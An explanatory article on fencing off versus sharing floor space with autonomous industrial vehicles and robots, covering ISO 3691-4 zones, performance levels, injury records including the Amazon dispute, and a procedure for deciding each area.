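# Segregation versus shared space for autonomous machines in industrial sites

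## Fenced zones, shared space and the rules that define them

Warehouses, factories, container ports and mines use driverless vehicles and mobile robots to move goods and ore. Many of these machines are heavy enough to crush a person, so sites generally either fence them off or let them share space with people and rely on sensors to prevent collisions. On a fenced warehouse floor, robots carry shelves of stock to workers outside the fence. When a technician opens the gate to fetch a fallen box, an interlock (a device that lets machines run only while a stated safe condition holds) stops the robots. In a shared aisle, a robot doing similar work drives among people on foot. When its laser scanner detects someone crossing its path, the robot brakes, waits and drives on.

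Segregation uses barriers, controlled entry or both to keep people out of the space where machines move. In shared space, people and machines use the same floor or road at the same time, and safety depends on detection, speed limits and stopping.

European law puts the choice in nearly the same terms. The EU Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex) covers "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning mobile machines whose essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. Such a machine must either operate in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby. Neither option takes priority, and the machine must meet both conditions where the risk assessment calls for it. The regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the safety equipment maker Pilz (2023).

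### The machines, and why mobility matters

An automated guided vehicle (AGV) follows set routes. If something blocks the route, the typical AGV stops until somebody clears it, as Weekly Safety's *Industrial Workplace Safety for Automated Guided Vehicles* explains. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) plans its own way around the obstacle. The distinction is useful, but Pratt's *Introduction to Industrial Mobile Robot Safety* (2022), slides by the interim chair of the US committee on mobile robots, describes the lines between the two as "blurring". Machines that carry a robot arm on a mobile base are called mobile manipulators.

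Ports use larger vehicles, which carry containers between the quay cranes and the storage yard. The best-known machine in mines is the driverless haul truck, which takes ore and waste rock away from the digging face. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline for mines in New South Wales, also covers autonomous loaders, dozers, graders, water carts, drill rigs and excavators.

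Industrial safety practice developed around robots that stay in one place. From the 1980s, factories bolted robot arms to the floor and fenced them in, and according to Pratt's slides, such systems still made up the majority of those sold in 2022. A worker has to walk up to a fixed robot to be in danger, usually intends to work with it, and can learn beforehand how to do so safely. A mobile robot, Pratt argues, "carries its hazard zone with it", so the entire facility is in effect its cell. It can come up behind a person who isn't working with it and may not have noticed it.

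A site with a fixed robot can limit training to the few people who work at its cell, but when a mobile robot shares the floor, the site has to train everyone who might cross its path, including cleaners, contractors and office staff on the way to the canteen. Segregation can be seen as an attempt to recreate the cell at the scale of a building, while shared space does without the cell and relies on protection built into the machine.

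### Four kinds of zone

The main international standard for these vehicles in warehouses and factories is ISO 3691-4. It speaks of driverless industrial trucks, a term that takes in both AGVs and AMRs. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the current edition, defines four kinds of space inside a site:

- **Operating zone:** any defined area in which a truck operates. Fences can define it, but so can floor markings, signs or simply the truck's navigation system.
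- **Operating hazard zone:** a part of the operating zone where a person can be exposed to a hazard. ISO's examples are places where trucks pick up or set down loads, and low clearances.
- **Restricted zone:** an enclosed operating space intended to keep out unauthorised persons.
- **Confined zone:** an enclosed operating space intended to keep out persons altogether.

The last two definitions differ only in the word "unauthorized", but the difference matters because authorized people may enter a restricted zone, while no one may enter a confined zone. Safety in a restricted zone therefore depends partly on who those people are and what they know.

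The standard uses "operating zone" in two senses. By definition it is any area where a truck runs, but it is also the label for the most open class of floor, where people may be present while trucks travel at full rated speed. An area qualifies for that class if it has enough clearance and the truck's personnel detection, the safety-rated system that senses people in its path, is active. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* reproduces an extract from the 2020 edition's zone table, in which an aisle with more than half a metre of room on every side is an operating zone while detection is active. If the truck mutes its detection (a planned, temporary switching-off, for example while docking at a rack), the same aisle becomes an operating hazard zone, with a crawling-speed limit and compulsory floor markings or extra warnings. The class of a zone therefore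 depends on the state of the truck as well as on the building, and a software setting can change it.

The US and ISO standards use "restricted" differently. ANSI/ITSDF B56.5, the older US standard for guided vehicles, defines a "restricted area" as one that has too little clearance and no escape route, or one that detection devices cannot protect, according to the 2019 definitions that Weekly Safety quotes. ISO defines a "restricted zone" by enclosure and permission to enter. A drawing marked only "restricted" could therefore mean either.

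The ISO zones form a scale from confined zones to open operating zones. Much of the middle is time-sharing, in which people and machines use the same floor at different times or under different rules. The fenced warehouse in the opening example is in the middle whenever its gate opens, because the robots use the floor until the interlock stops them and the technician uses it afterwards. A restricted zone can also have different rules at different times. Pilz notes that the 2023 edition lets trucks go faster in restricted zones if the site analyses the hazards in detail and adds further measures.

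Mines have their own term, the autonomous operating zone, for the designated area where machines may run in autonomous mode. It is mostly not a confined zone. The NSW Resources Regulator warns that people may be in the zone even when no one is on board the machines. They go in to inspect the workplace, repair machines, maintain roads and change over the operators of manually driven plant. The regulator takes one death as the maximum reasonable consequence if an operating machine meets a person there, and more than one if it meets a group.

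### The order of risk reduction

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, sets the order in which a designer should tackle a hazard. There are three steps:

1. Inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or shrinks it.
2. Safeguarding, which puts a guard or a protective device between the person and the hazard that remains.
3. Information for use: signs, signals, manuals and, through them, training.

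A designer may not skip ahead, for instance by painting a warning on the floor where a guard was feasible. The online guide *ISO 12100:2010* stresses that after each measure the designer goes back to hazard identification to check that the measure has not created a new hazard. A fence, for example, may leave a narrow gap in which a truck could trap somebody.

Fences and scanners both belong to the second step of this order, because a fence is a guard and a scanner that triggers a stop is a protective device. The order therefore doesn't rank one above the other. The first step includes lighter or slower trucks and layouts that give people no reason to be among the machines, such as those with work stations at the edge of the floor and maintenance points outside it. Segregation has an advantage under this order only to the extent that it removes the need to enter the machines' area. A fenced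 floor that technicians enter ten times a shift has much less of that advantage than it appears to have on a drawing.

The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 was still current in August 2026. National bodies had voted down two drafts of a successor, and a third was out for comment, according to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*. The drafts would add cybersecurity breaches and the "unintended self-developing behaviour" of applied AI to the machine states that a risk assessment must consider. IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software, says the drafts contain little specific guidance on either.

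### What a performance level means

Once safety depends on a scanner, a brake or a gate switch, the designer has to ask how often that device may fail. The usual answer is a performance level (PL), a grade from a to e in the standard ISO 13849-1. Each grade corresponds to a band of average probability that the safety function fails dangerously in any hour of operation:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
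| --- | --- |
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

A risk graph gives the performance level (PL) that a safety function needs, based on how severe the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. For a heavy truck in a busy shared aisle, the injury could be severe and exposure is frequent, so the function needs PL d if people can usually step aside and PL e if they can't. This is one reason the width of the gap beside a truck matters so much in the standards.

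ISO 3691-4 lists minimum performance levels (PL) for safety functions, so truck builders don't have to determine most of them themselves. TÜV Rheinland counts 27 safety functions in the 2020 edition's list. Personnel detection and control of the braking system need PL d, while control of the parking brake needs only PL b.

A fleet of 100 trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year accumulates 600,000 truck-hours annually. At PL d, one safety function would fail dangerously about 0.6 times a year across the fleet at the weak end of the band, and about 0.06 times at the strong end. A dangerous failure causes an injury only if someone is in the way before the fault is discovered, but operators of large fleets should expect such failures to happen.

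A performance level, such as "PL d" on a data sheet, also covers only failures of the safety function, so a truck that meets it can still hit someone. Even a working scanner and brake may not stop the truck in time if a person steps out a metre ahead of it. B56.5 includes the same caveat, and TÜV Rheinland lists people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path among the cases outside ISO 3691-4's scope.

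### Which standard covers what

| Standard | Machines | Whom or what it addresses | Edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, including AGVs and AMRs | Trucks and their systems; preparation of the floor | Second edition, 2023 |
| EN 1525 | Driverless industrial trucks (Europe) | Trucks and their systems | 1997; superseded in 2020 |
| ANSI/ITSDF B56.5 | Guided industrial vehicles; automated functions of manned ones | Users and manufacturers, in separate parts | 2024 |
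| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots | Part 1 manufacturers, Part 2 integrators, Part 3 users | 2020 (reaffirmed 2026), 2023, 2026 |
| ISO 17757 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines | Machines, their systems and site infrastructure | 2019; confirmed 2024 |

EN 1525 matters mainly because documents for older trucks still cite it. It defined two special zones, and ISO 3691-4 adds a third, the confined zone. EN 1525 also had a weaker detection requirement. As TÜV Rheinland points out, the detection system only had to generate a signal that would enable the brakes to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to actually stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, so a builder must now prove that the whole chain works, from sensor to brake.

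The United States has two families of standards for autonomous industrial machines. B56.5 comes from the forklift industry and dates back to 1978, according to ANSI (2019). It also covers vehicles that were built for a driver and later converted to run without one. R15.08 comes from the robot industry and is published by the trade association A3. Its third part, released in April 2026, gives users their own duties, including managing changes to the site (A3, 2026).

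Which family of standards applies depends on the machine. Pratt explains that an AMR in an industrial setting falls under R15.08, but an AGV does so only if it carries a robot arm. ISO 3691-4 also names AMRs among its examples, so a manufacturer who sells on both sides of the Atlantic may have to satisfy both standards. ISO 3691-4 prescribes a performance level for each function, while the first part of R15.08 leaves the level to the risk assessment and provides criteria for choosing it.

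None of these standards is law by itself. In the EU, a manufacturer who follows a standard listed for the regulation in the Official Journal is presumed to comply with that regulation. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no specific standard for robots, and its forklift rules are written for trucks with drivers. That leaves the employer's general duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, as Weekly Safety notes.

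### What ISO 3691-4 leaves out

ISO 3691-4 has a long list of exclusions, and three of them catch real projects.

ISO 3691-4 does not cover the additional hazards of trucks in public zones, meaning space open to people without specific training, instruction or awareness, and refers instead to ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots. A hospital corridor or a shop during opening hours is a public zone, even if the robot is the same model that works in a warehouse. ANSI says the first part of R15.08 is likewise primarily for sites where the people around the robots have been trained to interact with them safely.

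Public roads are also out of scope, so a driverless truck that crosses one between two halves of a site needs another basis for operating on that stretch, however short.

The standard does not count remotely controlled trucks as driverless. ISO 17757 likewise leaves remote control to a separate standard, ISO 15817, according to BSI, the British standards body. This matters for sites that plan to have a person take over a stuck vehicle from a control room, because the vehicle may come under different rules at the moment of takeover. The EU regulation has separate requirements for remote-controlled machinery, which must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a set time.

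Other exclusions cover operation in freezers or explosive atmospheres and loads such as molten metal or acids. A two-legged robot needs its own standards because it can fall over when a stop cuts its power.

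## What the injury records show

The standards describe how a fenced zone or a shared floor should protect people, but nobody compiled the main injury records to find out which does so better. Four studies count deaths, injuries or insurance claims involving robots of all kinds, mostly arms bolted to the floor. Amazon's warehouses and the mines of Western Australia provide rates, which are more useful than counts, but those rates compare automated work with manual work rather than fenced zones with shared floors.

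### Deaths in the United States

The longest record covers deaths. In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023), a researcher at the federal occupational safety institute NIOSH, searched the US government's census of fatal work injuries. The census had no code for robots, so Layne searched the written description of each death for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "AGV", then read each match. Layne found 41 robot-related deaths over the 26 years.

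Stationary robots account for 34 of the 41 deaths (83%) and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases the robot touched the victim while moving under its own power. Twenty-four of the descriptions mention maintenance. Seventeen of those name the task, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Such jobs are short and mostly unplanned, and they bring a person within reach of a machine that may still have power. This is probably the study's most useful finding for designers of fenced sites, since a fence does little to protect a technician who has to go inside it. The records don't show how many of the 24 died inside a fence, because only ten of the 41 descriptions mention a cell, cage or light curtain.

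Maintenance deaths also seem to have become more common, rising from 42% of the cases up to 2004 to 73% of those after. But the case descriptions also improved. The type of robot appears in 53% of the earlier descriptions and 91% of the later ones, so better record-keeping may explain some or all of the rise. Layne treats the maintenance figures as lower bounds and thinks the total is also too low, partly because the search terms left out "AMR" and "manipulator".

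The number of deaths hardly changed, staying between seven and nine in each period of five or six years. Meanwhile, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If installations in American factories followed a roughly similar trend, the risk per robot fell substantially. The census can't confirm this because it doesn't record the number of robots or the hours people spent near them.

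### Severe injuries, claims and the Korean accidents

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, by Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), uses a different US source, the Severe Injury Reports that employers must send to OSHA after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. They found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, most often severed fingers or broken bones in the head or torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

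The difference makes sense because an arm works at the height of hands and heads, while a vehicle hits people at the height of its chassis and wheels. Sanders and colleagues conclude that collision avoidance has to detect individual extremities. This matters for the design of shared floors because a truck that reliably stops for a standing person may still run over a foot.

The mobile share of injuries here (30%) and the mobile share of deaths (17%) don't show that mobile robots injure more and kill less, or that they are catching up with stationary robots, because the two figures cover different years and use different thresholds. OSHA's reports automatically include a lost fingertip but include a badly bruised leg only if a hospital admits the worker, which pushes up the count for stationary robots. The reports also leave out states that run their own safety agencies, including Michigan,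 which tied with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's study.

Insurance claims include less serious injuries. In *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 2,399 claims through a keyword search. Three reviewers read each claim and classified 1,076 as robot-related. In 85% of these, the worker needed only medical care or missed at most a week of work.

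The result most likely to be quoted is that 815 of the claims (76%) involved "robotic arms for collaborative applications" in a shared workspace. The coding is too imprecise to show that sharing space caused three-quarters of the injuries. The reviewers had only one to three sentences describing each incident. They looked for a collaborative application, and their examples were assembly, material handling, quality inspection and welding, which fenced robots also do every day. The claims start in 2001, whereas the safety standards for collaborative arms that Suresh and colleagues credit with reducing injuries date from 2012 and 2016. Many of the 815 must have involved ordinary industrial robots with somebody working at or near them.

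Vehicles fit the scheme even less well. In one claim, a worker reached under an AGV for a safety switch and a wheel ran over his hand. The reviewers coded the AGV as "autonomous" and therefore not as collaborative, so the accident falls outside the 76%, even though an unfenced driverless vehicle is close to the clearest case of shared space.

Reviewers separately coded whether each robot was caged, which is more relevant to fencing. They recorded 150 claims with a caged robot and 336 with an uncaged one, and couldn't tell in the other 590. Caged robots therefore accounted for between 14% and 69% of the claims, depending on how many of those 590 robots had cages.

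An injury can be classed as "robot-related" even if no robot hit anyone. Overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, accounts for 21% of the Ohio claims, and falls, slips and trips account for another 11%. In 202 claims the robot had no power. Only 64 claims involved mobile robots, and only four came from the transport, warehousing and utilities sector, partly because very large employers tend to insure themselves, which leaves them out of the state's data. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about Ohio's factories but almost none about its warehouses.

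Costs are a useful check on claim counts, because a site could halve its claims and still have more serious harm than before. Claims with eight or more days off work were 15% of the total but 91% of the $8.3 million cost, and six cases of permanent total disability made up about half of that cost.

The Korean record is the largest of the national records here that cover only accidents. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analysed 369 accidents reported between 2009 and 2019. Robots caught or crushed the worker in 52% and collided with the worker in 36%. Some 43% happened during maintenance and 46% during operation, but "operation" is misleading, since the typical cases were a worker checking on products, dealing with an emergency or removing debris without stopping the robot properly. Like the deaths in Layne's data, these and the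 maintenance cases suggest that people get hurt when they step in to fix something.

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents to unsafe behaviour, including 148 to "access to dangerous places or parts". They trace this behaviour to haste, heavy workloads and tight deadlines. A machine designer would classify many of these accidents differently. If a worker could reach a moving robot, the guard was missing, someone had bypassed it, or the entry procedure gave the worker a reason not to stop the robot first. Classifying such accidents as unsafe behaviour attributes them to the worker, even though changing the gate may be the way to prevent them.

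The study has its own weaknesses. It gives 2007 as the year with the fewest accidents, which is outside the period it covers. It also reports more than twice as many robot accidents as in other OECD countries without adjusting for the number of robots in each country, and it doesn't separate fenced robots from unfenced ones.

### Why counts cannot rank the two designs

Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the 41 American deaths, 70% of the severe accidents and 87% of the Ohio claims in these studies. But they have been in factories since the 1960s and still made up most sales in 2022, so these shares don't show that they are more dangerous than mobile robots. That comparison requires the number of hours each kind ran near people, which nobody collected. If stationary robots accounted for 95% of those hours, mobile robots would have caused 17% of the deaths in 5% of the time, making them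 about four times as deadly per hour. If stationary robots accounted for 70%, mobile robots would be about half as deadly per hour.

Seven deaths is also a small number, consistent with a true long-run average of anywhere from about three to 14 for such a period.

Classifying robots as stationary or mobile doesn't show whether they were separated from people, since a fixed arm can work beside people without a fence and a mobile robot can always operate behind one. Both Layne and Sanders and colleagues sorted their cases by whether the robot moved about because the case descriptions usually include that detail, but seldom include who was allowed to be where.

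Hours of exposure would help, but they have a trap in them. Take two imaginary warehouses that move the same number of pallets:

| | Fenced | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injuries a year | 1 | 4 |
| Hours people spend among the machines | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Injuries per million of those hours | 1,000 | 40 |

In the table's invented numbers, an hour inside the fence is 25 times as dangerous as an hour on the shared floor, but the fenced warehouse injures fewer people for the same work. A fence protects people by reducing the hours they spend among machines, and a rate per hour of exposure doesn't count that benefit. Someone choosing between the designs should therefore compare injuries for the same output, while someone writing the rules for entering a fenced zone needs the rate per hour inside it, or per entry. A vendor with either kind of product could pick the row that makes its product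 look safer.

A site can collect most of what the national records lack by logging machine hours, the hours people spend within reach of the machines, entries through each gate, and whether a person was inside a fenced zone when injured. For the national records, Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number to injury reports. Layne wrote in 2023 that the US statistics bureau was considering a code for robots, which would at least end the reliance on keywords.

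### The Amazon dispute

Amazon, like other US employers, reports warehouse injuries as a rate per 100 full-time workers, which by convention means per 200,000 hours worked. Comparisons of its warehouses with and without robots have produced three sets of results that seem to contradict each other, although having both kinds under one management should make the comparison easy.

Reveal's *Amazon’s robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020) used leaked internal records with weekly data from more than 150 Amazon warehouses for 2016 to 2019. Among warehouses of the most common type, which ship small and medium-sized items, the serious injury rate was more than 50% higher at those with robots. The Strategic Organizing Center (SOC), a coalition of labour unions, found a similar gap for 2019, when robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, 54% more than other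 sites (quoted in Anway, *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*).

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) reports a more mixed result, associating warehouse robots with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. According to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, the sample covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020. The catalogue entry for Burtch and colleagues' 2023 working paper lists the method as a triple difference, which compares changes over time at some sites with changes at others and adds a third contrast to remove influences the first two would miss. This design is stronger than comparing two averages, but Amazon did not choose at random which sites got robots.

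Amazon announced that injury rates in 2022 were lower at its robotics sites. According to figures GeekWire obtained, the rates were 15% lower for recordable incidents and 18% lower for lost-time incidents.

Much of the disagreement arises because the parties count different injuries. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) gives the definitions that Burtch and colleagues used, and the Strategic Organizing Center's *In Denial* (2023) gives the union coalition's definitions and the official ones.

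| Measure | Worker misses work | Worker stays, on lighter or restricted duty | Treatment beyond first aid only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Severe" (Burtch and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| "Non-severe" (Burtch and colleagues) | No | Yes | Apparently |
| "Serious" (Reveal, SOC) | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Recordable" (Amazon) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Lost-time" (Amazon) | Yes | No | No |

Reveal counts a strained shoulder that puts a picker on light duty for a month as "serious", while Burtch and colleagues count it as "non-severe". Robots can therefore reduce severe injuries by Burtch's definition and increase serious injuries by Reveal's. If a site has four severe and four non-severe injuries per 100 workers, a 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in non-severe ones would change the rates to 2.4 and 7.1, raising the total from 8 to 9.5. Reveal would report an increase of nearly a fifth,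 even though far fewer people were missing work.

How far this reconciles the two depends on the starting mix, and here the published numbers cause some trouble. According to the Strategic Organizing Center, cases with lost time made up 80% of Amazon's serious injuries in 2018 and 26% in 2022. The same two percentages give very different totals with those mixes:

| Starting mix, per 8 injuries | Severe after | Non-severe after | Total after | Change |
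| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 severe, 4 non-severe | 2.4 | 7.1 | 9.5 | +18% |
| 6.4 severe, 1.6 non-severe (as in 2018) | 3.8 | 2.8 | 6.7 | −17% |
| 2.1 severe, 5.9 non-severe (as in 2022) | 1.2 | 10.5 | 11.7 | +47% |

The total rises only if non-severe cases initially make up more than about a third of injuries. In the years Reveal studied, their share across Amazon's network was between a fifth and about a third. The definitions can therefore explain how both findings might point in the directions they do, but not a figure close to Reveal's 50%. The rest may come from differences between robotic and other sites that Reveal didn't adjust for, such as age, size or staff experience. The shares above are also for the whole company, and the non-robotic sites may have had a different mix of injuries.

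The split between severe and non-severe injuries has a second problem, which could affect the 40% itself. In 2018 Amazon introduced a programme that gives injured workers temporary light duties. The rate of lost-time injuries then fell from 5.5 per 100 workers in 2018 to 1.7 in 2022, while the light-duty rate rose from 1.4 to 4.9. The combined rate barely changed, from 6.9 to 6.6, so most of the apparent fall in severity was a change in what happened to workers after they got hurt. If robotic warehouses adopted the programme sooner or more fully than the others, they would have fewer severe and more non-severe injuries by comparison even if the robots made no difference. I know of no evidence that they did, and a careful triple difference may correct for part of the effect, but the possibility is worth checking before relying on the 40%.

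Relabelling doesn't account for Amazon's own figures. In 2022, 95% of recordable injuries at Amazon led to lost time or light duty, so "recordable" and "serious" meant almost the same thing. If recordable incidents were 15% lower at robotic sites and lost-time incidents were 18% lower, the remaining, milder injuries must have been about 14% lower, rather than 77% higher.

Both findings could be accurate for the years they cover. Suresh and colleagues cite research on developing countries in which injury rates rose in the first years after robots arrived and fell later, and Amazon was redesigning its workstations in the meantime. But Amazon's comparison has the weakest method of the three. It covers only one year, and GeekWire notes that the company did not give the number of sites in each group or the same breakdown for earlier years. Reveal compared warehouses of one type, but if Amazon's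 non-robotic group included more sites that handle bulky goods, its robotic group would look better for reasons unrelated to robots.

The two sides also dispute the accuracy of injury records. Amazon told US senators that it decided in 2016 to report every injury, however minor, and that other companies under-report. The Strategic Organizing Center points to OSHA citations for unrecorded injuries at two Amazon sites, 26 cases at one and 11 at the other. The Senate HELP Committee devoted a chapter of its investigation to the allegation that Amazon manipulates injury data. If under-recording differs between robotic and other sites, no choice of definition will make their injury rates comparable.

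Newer publications have not settled the question. The article by Burtch and colleagues came out in 2025 and the Ohio study in March 2026, but both cover injuries from 2020 or earlier. The Strategic Organizing Center (2024), using data through 2023, reported that Amazon's overall injury rate fell by less than 2% from 2020 to 2023, but that figure does not separate robotic sites from the rest.

### Fenced robots and the pace of work

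The robots' location is the most important fact about the Amazon studies for the choice between fences and shared space. The main type was the drive unit, which carries shelves to workers at fixed stations. GeekWire describes many of Amazon's robots as working behind fences, where technicians in signalling vests go in to service them. Amazon unveiled Proteus, which it calls its first fully autonomous mobile robot designed to work safely among people, only in 2022, after the period studied by Reveal and by Burtch and colleagues.

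The extra injuries were mostly not collisions, since a fence keeps pickers away from the drive units. An internal Amazon report obtained by Reveal attributed 74% of the 2018 injuries among stowers and pickers at robotic warehouses to ergonomic problems, like repetition and bending. The robots had taken over the walking and left pickers with the reaching and lifting, so pickers who used to find and scan about 100 items an hour now faced targets of up to 400. Burtch and colleagues also analysed workers' online posts, which describe the job as less exhausting than in an older warehouse but far more repetitive.

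Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to this faster pace. The rise was sharpest around Prime Day and the winter holidays, when the same robots handle many more orders. This fits their explanation, but busy weeks also bring other risks. For Prime Day 2019, Amazon's safety staff listed compulsory overtime and the arrival of 1,200 to 2,000 seasonal workers at each robotic site in one region as "high-risk situations".

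In March 2020 Amazon stopped disciplining workers for missing productivity targets, and its injury rate for that year fell by nearly 27%. The targets came back in October, and the rate rose again in 2021. The Strategic Organizing Center takes this as proof that pace drives injuries. I find it suggestive, but the pandemic changed much else in those buildings at the same time. Amazon's trial of rotating workers between jobs is perhaps more useful to a site manager. Rotation reduced injuries at robotic warehouses, but half of the pilot sites suspended it for Prime week.

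Fences can still protect workers from moving machines, but they don't prevent injuries from the pace of work. Pickers must still keep up with the shelves arriving at the opening in the fence, at whatever speed the robots allow and managers demand. A shared floor where AMRs bring goods to pickers at the same speed would have the same problem, plus the risk of collisions. Judging a layout by collisions alone would miss most of the harm in the Amazon data.

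### Driverless trucks in Western Australian mines

Pascoe and colleagues used 998 incidents to compare manual and driverless haul trucks at mines in Western Australia. Manual trucks had 968 incidents per million hours of operation. Driverless trucks had 866, which is about 11% lower.

Most incidents in the mining figures must be events in which nobody was hurt, presumably damage and near misses. At 968 incidents per million hours, a truck that runs 6,000 hours a year would have nearly six a year. Amazon's rate of serious injuries in 2019, which its critics regard as scandalous, was 7.7 per 100 workers, or about 39 per million hours worked. Minor incidents are still worth recording because they can expose weaknesses before somebody dies. But the 11% drop in incidents can't be used to estimate the drop in deaths. At these rates, 998 incidents correspond to only a little over a million truck-hours,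 or fewer than 200 trucks running for a year, and deaths are too rare to compare over so few hours.

Even the 11% figure is uncertain. In the most favourable case, where the incidents are split evenly between the two kinds of truck and are independent of each other, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% fewer incidents for driverless trucks to 1% more. A modest improvement is most likely, but the data don't quite rule out no improvement.

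Similar totals can also come from quite different accidents. A driverless truck has no driver to fall asleep or misjudge a corner, but its safety depends on detecting obstacles, on a map that matches the road, and on people in nearby manned vehicles knowing what it will do next. A mine that automates its fleet therefore can't keep its old precautions and expect 11% fewer accidents. Its fatigue programme no longer covers the trucks, and an out-of-date map has become a hazard.

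Automation also brings controls on who may enter an autonomous operating zone and how. Those controls, rather than the trucks, may explain some of the difference between 968 and 866, and a comparison of manual with driverless fleets cannot separate the two effects.

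## Deciding which areas to fence and which to share

The injury records don't show whether fences or shared floors are safer overall, and a site rarely needs the same answer throughout, so it makes more sense to decide area by area. A warehouse can have a storage block that nobody enters for hours, an aisle that pickers cross every minute, and a loading dock where lorry drivers from other companies arrive unannounced. The decision for each area depends on who enters and how often, how much energy the machine carries, whether its sensors can reliably detect people there, how much room a person has to get out of the way, and how much work would be lost under each design.

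### A procedure for each area

Whether people and machines can acceptably share an area depends on the machines' energy, how well they detect people, and how much space people have to escape. The cheapest acceptable design to run then depends on how often people enter and how much working time is lost under each design. A planner who starts with throughput may settle on a design before finding out whether it's safe.

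1. List everyone who enters the area, including cleaners, technicians and contractors, with how often they enter and how long they stay. Look for entries that a change of layout would remove, such as moving a charger to the edge of the floor.
2. Work out the machine's energy at its planned speed with its heaviest load, and find the places where it could pin a person against something.
3. Check that the sensors detect people as they will actually appear there, for instance a technician kneeling behind the end of a rack. Mark every stretch where the truck mutes its detection.
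4. Measure the clearance on both sides along the whole route, using the widest load.
5. If the results allow sharing, compare the time that each design loses. If they don't, lower the speed, change the layout or the machine, or separate people from machines by a fence or by time.

Sites usually know who is allowed to enter an area, but often don't know how many times a day people enter it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a way to measure this in cells with a fixed robot arm. A camera box tracks people in the cell and combines their positions over time into a heatmap. The method then calculates a permissible speed and safety distance for the layout, proposes new laser scanner settings, and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space.

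The arms in these cells stop when someone enters an inner field and run at normal speed when the outer field is clear. When someone is in the outer field, speed increases linearly with their distance from the arm, so a person halfway across that field slows the arm to half speed.

A site could record a similar heatmap of an aisle before any trucks arrive, but people may walk differently once vehicles share the aisle. A heatmap also gives most weight to common events. A technician who clears a jam once a week would barely show up on it, although jam-clearing and similar tasks feature prominently in Layne's record of deaths. The list in step 1 should therefore also draw on the maintenance log.

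### Clearances and speeds in ISO 3691-4

Annex A of ISO 3691-4 converts detection and escape space into a speed limit and a zone class. These are its main figures in the 2020 edition:

| Clearance beside the truck | Personnel detection | Maximum speed | Zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 500 mm on both sides | Active | Rated speed | Operating zone |
| More than 500 mm on both sides | Muted | 0.3 m/s | Operating hazard zone, with floor markings or extra warnings |
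| 100–500 mm on one side | Active | 1.2 m/s | Operating hazard zone, with warnings and signs |

The first two rows come from TÜV Rheinland's extract and also assume more than 500 mm between the truck and any fixed structure ahead. The third comes from a worked example in Pilz's *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021).

ISO 13854, the standard on gaps that avoid crushing, sets a minimum gap of 500 mm for a whole body and 100 mm for a hand. With more than 500 mm of clearance, a person has room to stand while a truck passes. In a 300 mm gap the truck could crush the person's chest, so it has to go slower, which gives the scanner and the person more time to react and makes any impact weaker. A truck with muted detection relies on the person to move away, which is easier at 0.3 m/s, about a fifth of walking pace.

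Escape space can partly make up for missing detection. A footnote in the 2020 table allows a truck to restart automatically in certain cases where detection is muted, if there is more than 500 mm of space on at least one side or ahead and the risk assessment permits it.

An example from Pilz shows how one person standing in an aisle can change how the aisle is classified. An AGV delivers material along the side of a production hall, with at least 500 mm free on each side, so it runs at full speed. If a person stands in the middle of the aisle, the AGV has to stop. If the person stands near one side, the AGV may steer around them, shrinking its detection fields and slowing down if necessary, as long as it keeps 500 mm clear. But if steering around the person leaves only 100–500 mm to the wall, the site must declare that side an operating hazard zone and limit the AGV to 1.2 m/s there.

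For a truck one metre wide, the minimum aisle is about 2 m. Passing a person who takes up half a metre against one wall requires about 2.5 m, for the person, the truck and two half-metre gaps. In an aisle between roughly 2.1 and 2.5 m wide, the truck can get past only by squeezing towards the wall. The truck's function for routing around people is not safety-rated, so the site can't rely on it to keep the truck out of such gaps. The site has to mark the hazard zone in advance or set the truck to stop and wait. If it allows passing, it also has to verify that the scanner fields and speed change correctly.

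All these numbers are from the 2020 edition. ISO updated Annex A for the 2023 edition, whose introduction mentions "further specified clearances" and "guarding for specific zones", but the foreword doesn't list the changes. Annex A is normative, so a site has to follow it to claim conformity. Designers can use 0.3 and 1.2 m/s for early planning but should take the final limits from the 2023 tables.

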